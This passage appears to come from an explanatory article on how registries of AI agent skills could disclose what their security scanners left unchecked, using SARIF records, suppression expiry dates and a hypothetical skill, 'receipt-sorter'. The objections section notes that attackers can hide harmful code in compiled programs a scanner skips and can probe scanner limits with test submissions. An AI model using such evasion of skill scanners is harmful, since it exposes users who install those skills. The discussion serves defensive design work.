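SARIF can hold nearly all of this, but not always in a standard field. A log can list the four files and give each one a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that shows whether the file has changed. OASIS's *sarif 2.1.0*, the machine-readable definition of the format, includes a role, `analysisTarget`, for files the scanner was told to scan, but this role doesn't prove that the scanner read them. The skipped program and the two packages would appear as notifications.

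The suppression would look like this:

```json
"suppressions": [{
  "kind": "external",
  "status": "accepted",
  "justification": "Used only to log in to the user's mail server",
  "properties": {
    "owner": "Priya Nair",
    "expires": "2027-03-01"
  }
}]
```

The owner and expiry date are under `properties`, where SARIF allows custom entries, so other software may not recognise them. A program that doesn't support `expires` would keep hiding the finding after 1 March, so the registry has to enforce the date itself and remove the suppression from later logs. A future version of SARIF could fix this by adding standard fields for both.

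#### Why a percentage can mislead

It would be tempting to replace the list of unchecked items with one number. The scanner read four of the five files in `receipt-sorter`, so the registry could report 80% coverage. But that number depends heavily on what the registry counts. Suppose that the four files come to 20 kilobytes and the compiled program to 4,980, and that the two packages contain 195 files between them:

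| Method of counting | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Files in the skill's package | 80% |
| Kilobytes in the skill's package | 0.4% |
| Files in the skill and its two packages | 2% |

Each figure is correct, but none measures the risk. Counting by size would give a large photograph more weight than a short script that deletes files. Including the packages in the count is better in principle, but the registry can't do that without fetching them.

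The author can also raise the percentage without making the skill any safer. If they add 95 harmless text files, the scanner will have read 99 of 100 files and still skipped the only compiled program. A percentage is more useful on a page like GitHub's, where the developers who see it usually have no reason to cheat and can look up the missing files.

A registry would do better to name what was not checked, starting with anything that can run. A user learns more from "1 program not checked" than from "80% checked", and an author can't lower that count by adding files.

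### Objections to disclosure

#### It adds noise

Almost every scan leaves something out, so a notice about unchecked material on every skill could cause alert fatigue, as Snyk's W012 warning might.

This is a good argument against giving every gap equal prominence. An unread image usually matters much less than an unread program, so a registry could list both in the full record but only unread programs in the summary. It could also describe gaps in neutral wording and keep warning colours for evidence of harm. The objection doesn't justify leaving gaps out of the full record, because only readers who look for them there will see them.

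#### It helps attackers

If a report shows that the scanner skips compiled programs, an attacker will know to put harmful code in one. This is a real drawback, but attackers can also learn a scanner's limits by reading its documentation, running an open-source scanner on their own computers, or submitting harmless test skills to see what it flags. The oversized skill that Unit 42 found had already exploited such a limit. Keeping limits secret may slow down careless attackers, but it leaves honest users less informed than determined attackers.

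A registry can still keep some details private. For example, it could report that it didn't check a file because of its size without giving the exact limit. SARIF lets a scanner replace sensitive text, such as a password in a command, with a marker showing that something was removed. Similarly, under the 2026 SBOM guidance, an author who withholds information must disclose that they are doing so.

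The stronger protection is to withhold a "Pass" from a skill with an unread program until a person has examined the program. An attacker then gains little from knowing that the scanner can't read it.

#### Nobody will read it

The experiments on safety marks give this objection some support, since many people misread the browser padlock or ignored it. AI agents may be no better, because the assistant in Shan's trials hardly ever opened the evidence it was given.

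But a record has uses that a badge doesn't, even if most users never open it. A company can set its software to refuse any skill with an unread program, if the record has a field for this that the software can check. After an attack, investigators can use the record to find every skill that depended on the compromised package. Reviewers can also use it to find suppressions that are about to expire.

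The objection is mostly right for people who decide by glancing at a page, and a link to a full record won't help them much. The registry has to put the main gap in what was checked next to the verdict, or change the verdict. Anthropic's scanning service for organisations changes the verdict, using a caution banner.

#### It can be wrong

A report can list only the gaps that the scanner detected. The record for `receipt-sorter` lists two packages because they appear in the skill's files. If the unread program downloads a third package, the record won't include it. A detailed list may then look more complete than it is, and users could trust it more than they would have trusted a badge. A line such as "The unchecked program may use other files" would help, but it would make the report slightly longer.

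### Which designs have been tested

Researchers have tested browser icons with users, but no published user test seems to cover the designs discussed here: a line about unchecked items, a count of suppressed findings, an expiry date, or a label that separates "unknown" from "clean". The standards bodies and agencies chose their fields through expert discussion, which is a reasonable way to decide what a file should contain but gives little evidence about what people will understand from a screen.

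A registry could run such a test fairly cheaply by showing people the page for `receipt-sorter` with the badge, the one-line summary or the full record, chosen at random, and asking whether they would install the skill and what they think the scanner checked. If 50% of people would install it after seeing the badge and 40% after seeing the summary, the registry would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

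The test would also need a skill that the scanner had read completely, because a summary could reduce installations simply by frightening people. A good summary should make people more cautious about `receipt-sorter` and leave their willingness to install the fully scanned skill about the same. The question about what the scanner checked is just as important, since it directly measures whether people believe the scan covered more than it did.
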